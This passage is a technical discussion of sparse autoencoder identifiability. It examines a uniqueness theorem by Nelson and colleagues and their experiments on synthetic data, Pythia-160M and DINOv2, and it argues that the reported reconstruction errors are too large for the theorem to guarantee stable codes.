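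The dictionary of 64 spikes and 64 sinusoids shows how the condition can fail to rule out such a competitor. Suppose that an encoder with k = 8 uses every set of eight spikes, and every set of eight sinusoids except the evenly spaced ones. The only dependent sets of 16 atoms combine evenly spaced spikes with evenly spaced sinusoids, so the atoms in every observed union are independent and the condition holds with some δ < 1. But a signal made of eight evenly spaced spikes of equal value has a second code, which uses eight evenly spaced sinusoids. The condition does not rule out this code because the encoder never uses its support.

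The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues compares two SAEs trained on the same kind of data. It assumes that

- both dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry property, with the same δ < 1, on unions of their observed supports;
- for every atom, two observed supports share that atom and no other;
- the codes on each observed support vary enough to fill a set of positive volume;
- activation vectors have length at most B, and both SAEs reconstruct them to within a small ε.

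Then there is a single matching of the atoms, with signs, that brings both dictionaries and all codes close together. Let x be a code from one SAE and x′ the matched code from the other. The theorem gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·ρ·(B + ε)/(1 − δ),

where matched atoms differ by at most 2ρ. The first term is the noisy bound for a known dictionary, and the second accounts for the difference between the dictionaries. For fixed δ, ρ is proportional to √k·ε/ζ. Here ζ measures how widely a group of k codes spreads in all directions, and it is the smallest singular value of the matrix that these codes form.

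The proof uses an idea from Hillar and Sommer. If k vectors share a support in both SAEs, the atoms that each decoder uses for them must nearly reproduce the subspace the vectors span, so the two decoders' subspaces are close. Intersecting such subspaces then identifies the individual atoms. While formalizing the proof for a computer to check, Nelson and colleagues discovered that their original assumption was too weak. It guaranteed k well-spread codes with the same support in the first SAE, but the proof also needs the corresponding vectors to share a support in the second SAE. The third condition above adds this requirement.

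The repair makes the theorem's constants useless at the common size. The second SAE might spread the codes from one support over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ of its own supports, so the proof can rely on only about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷ of the volume. A set that small may be a slab so thin that ζ is below 10⁻⁹⁶, and the formula in the proof gives a value below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. The permitted error is at most ζ/152 for k = 40, so no SAE could meet the condition with either value. ζ could be far larger if the second SAE uses only a few supports for such codes in practice, but someone would have to measure that for each pair of SAEs.

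### Synthetic data and Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type with different seeds, using the common size of 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. They matched the atoms between runs and measured how closely the codes agreed. The overlap of two supports is the number of atoms they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two supports of size 40 with an overlap of 0.40 share about 23 atoms.

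The experiments compare a standard TopK SAE with three variants. AbsTopK keeps the forty entries with the largest absolute values, which can be negative. The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a training penalty that encourages the restricted isometry property, and iSAE-ME also replaces the encoder with one that performs five rounds of correction. Orthogonal matching pursuit also computes codes from the learned dictionaries, as a check on the encoders.

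| Data and SAE | Squared error | Mean cosine of matched atoms | Overlap, SAE encoder | Overlap, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
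| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The synthetic vectors in the table are exact 40-sparse combinations of random directions, so each has a unique code under the true dictionary. AbsTopK learns nearly the same dictionary in each run. Matching pursuit then gives nearly consistent codes, but AbsTopK's own encoder does not. With the better encoder, almost everything agrees between runs. TopK does poorly because the true codes have negative entries, which it cannot produce. The true codes are also unusually easy to find because they consist of the forty values largest in magnitude out of 4,096 Gaussian values, so no nonzero entry is much below 2.6 in absolute value.

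On activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, the better encoder again gives the lowest error, but its codes and dictionaries are now the least consistent. The penalty makes matching pursuit more consistent and the SAE encoder less consistent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle, and think the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations well. On DINOv2, an image model, the iSAE has the highest overlap, 0.585, and the better encoder again has the lowest.

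The overlap between the codes of two SAEs trained with different seeds does not measure whether those codes are unique. The SAEs reconstruct slightly different vectors, and each reconstruction may have a unique code under its own dictionary even if the two supports have little in common. Two encoders may also consistently choose the same code even when other codes fit equally well. Low overlap does show that the list of features active on a given activation vector depends on the seed. For TopK on Pythia-160M, about 17 of the 40 active atoms have no active counterpart in the other run.

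### The reported error in the uniqueness bound

The theorem requires a small error on almost every input, but the table gives only an average. Using the reported 0.166 for TopK in the noisy bound also requires knowing its units. Nelson and colleagues scale the activation vectors to length one and define the error as the squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction. If they had also divided by the 768 coordinates, even an output of zero would have an error of only 0.0013. So 0.166 means that the SAE leaves an average of 16.6 percent of the squared length unexplained. If the decoder's fixed offset accounts for much of the vectors' length, this share is larger after the offset is subtracted from them.

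At least some inputs have a squared error of 0.166 or more. A tolerance ε that covers all inputs is therefore at least √0.166 ≈ 0.41. Even in the ideal case δ = 0, the noisy bound then gives

‖x − z‖ ≤ 2 × 0.407 ≈ 0.81

for two codes x and z under the *same* dictionary. If forty equal entries account for the explained 83.4 percent, exchanging one atom moves the code by a squared distance of about 0.042. The bound permits 0.66, so it can't exclude a code that exchanges 15 of the forty atoms.

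A realistic δ weakens the bound further. For a typical set of 80 random atoms, the smallest factor that can multiply a squared length is about 0.46 instead of 1. This raises the bound to 1.2, which permits about 34 exchanges.

Nelson and colleagues can't determine the actual δ from their measurements. They average the squared distances from 1 of the eigenvalues of A_SᵀA_S for sets S of about 80 atoms, whereas δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1 in the worst union. An exact linear dependency among 80 atoms makes one eigenvalue zero, which contributes only 1/80 = 0.0125 to the average. They also use the 80 largest encoder outputs for a single input as a substitute for a difficult pair of inputs. The average is 0.183 for TopK on Pythia-160M and 0.114 for the iSAE, compared with about 0.103 for random atoms. The penalty thus brings the dictionary close to a random one by this measure,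 but some set of about 80 atoms could still be linearly dependent.

The theorem about two trained SAEs requires much more accuracy. At the largest possible ζ, which is about 1 for activation vectors of length one and perpendicular atoms, the permitted ε is 1/152 ≈ 0.0066, or a squared error of about 0.004 percent of the squared length. The TopK SAE's error is some 60 times larger in length. The iSAE-ME's squared error on synthetic data is 0.001, which is still about five times too large in length, although its runs agree almost perfectly. So the condition is far from necessary for stability. But none of the four SAEs on Pythia-160M is nearly accurate enough for the theorem to guarantee stable codes.
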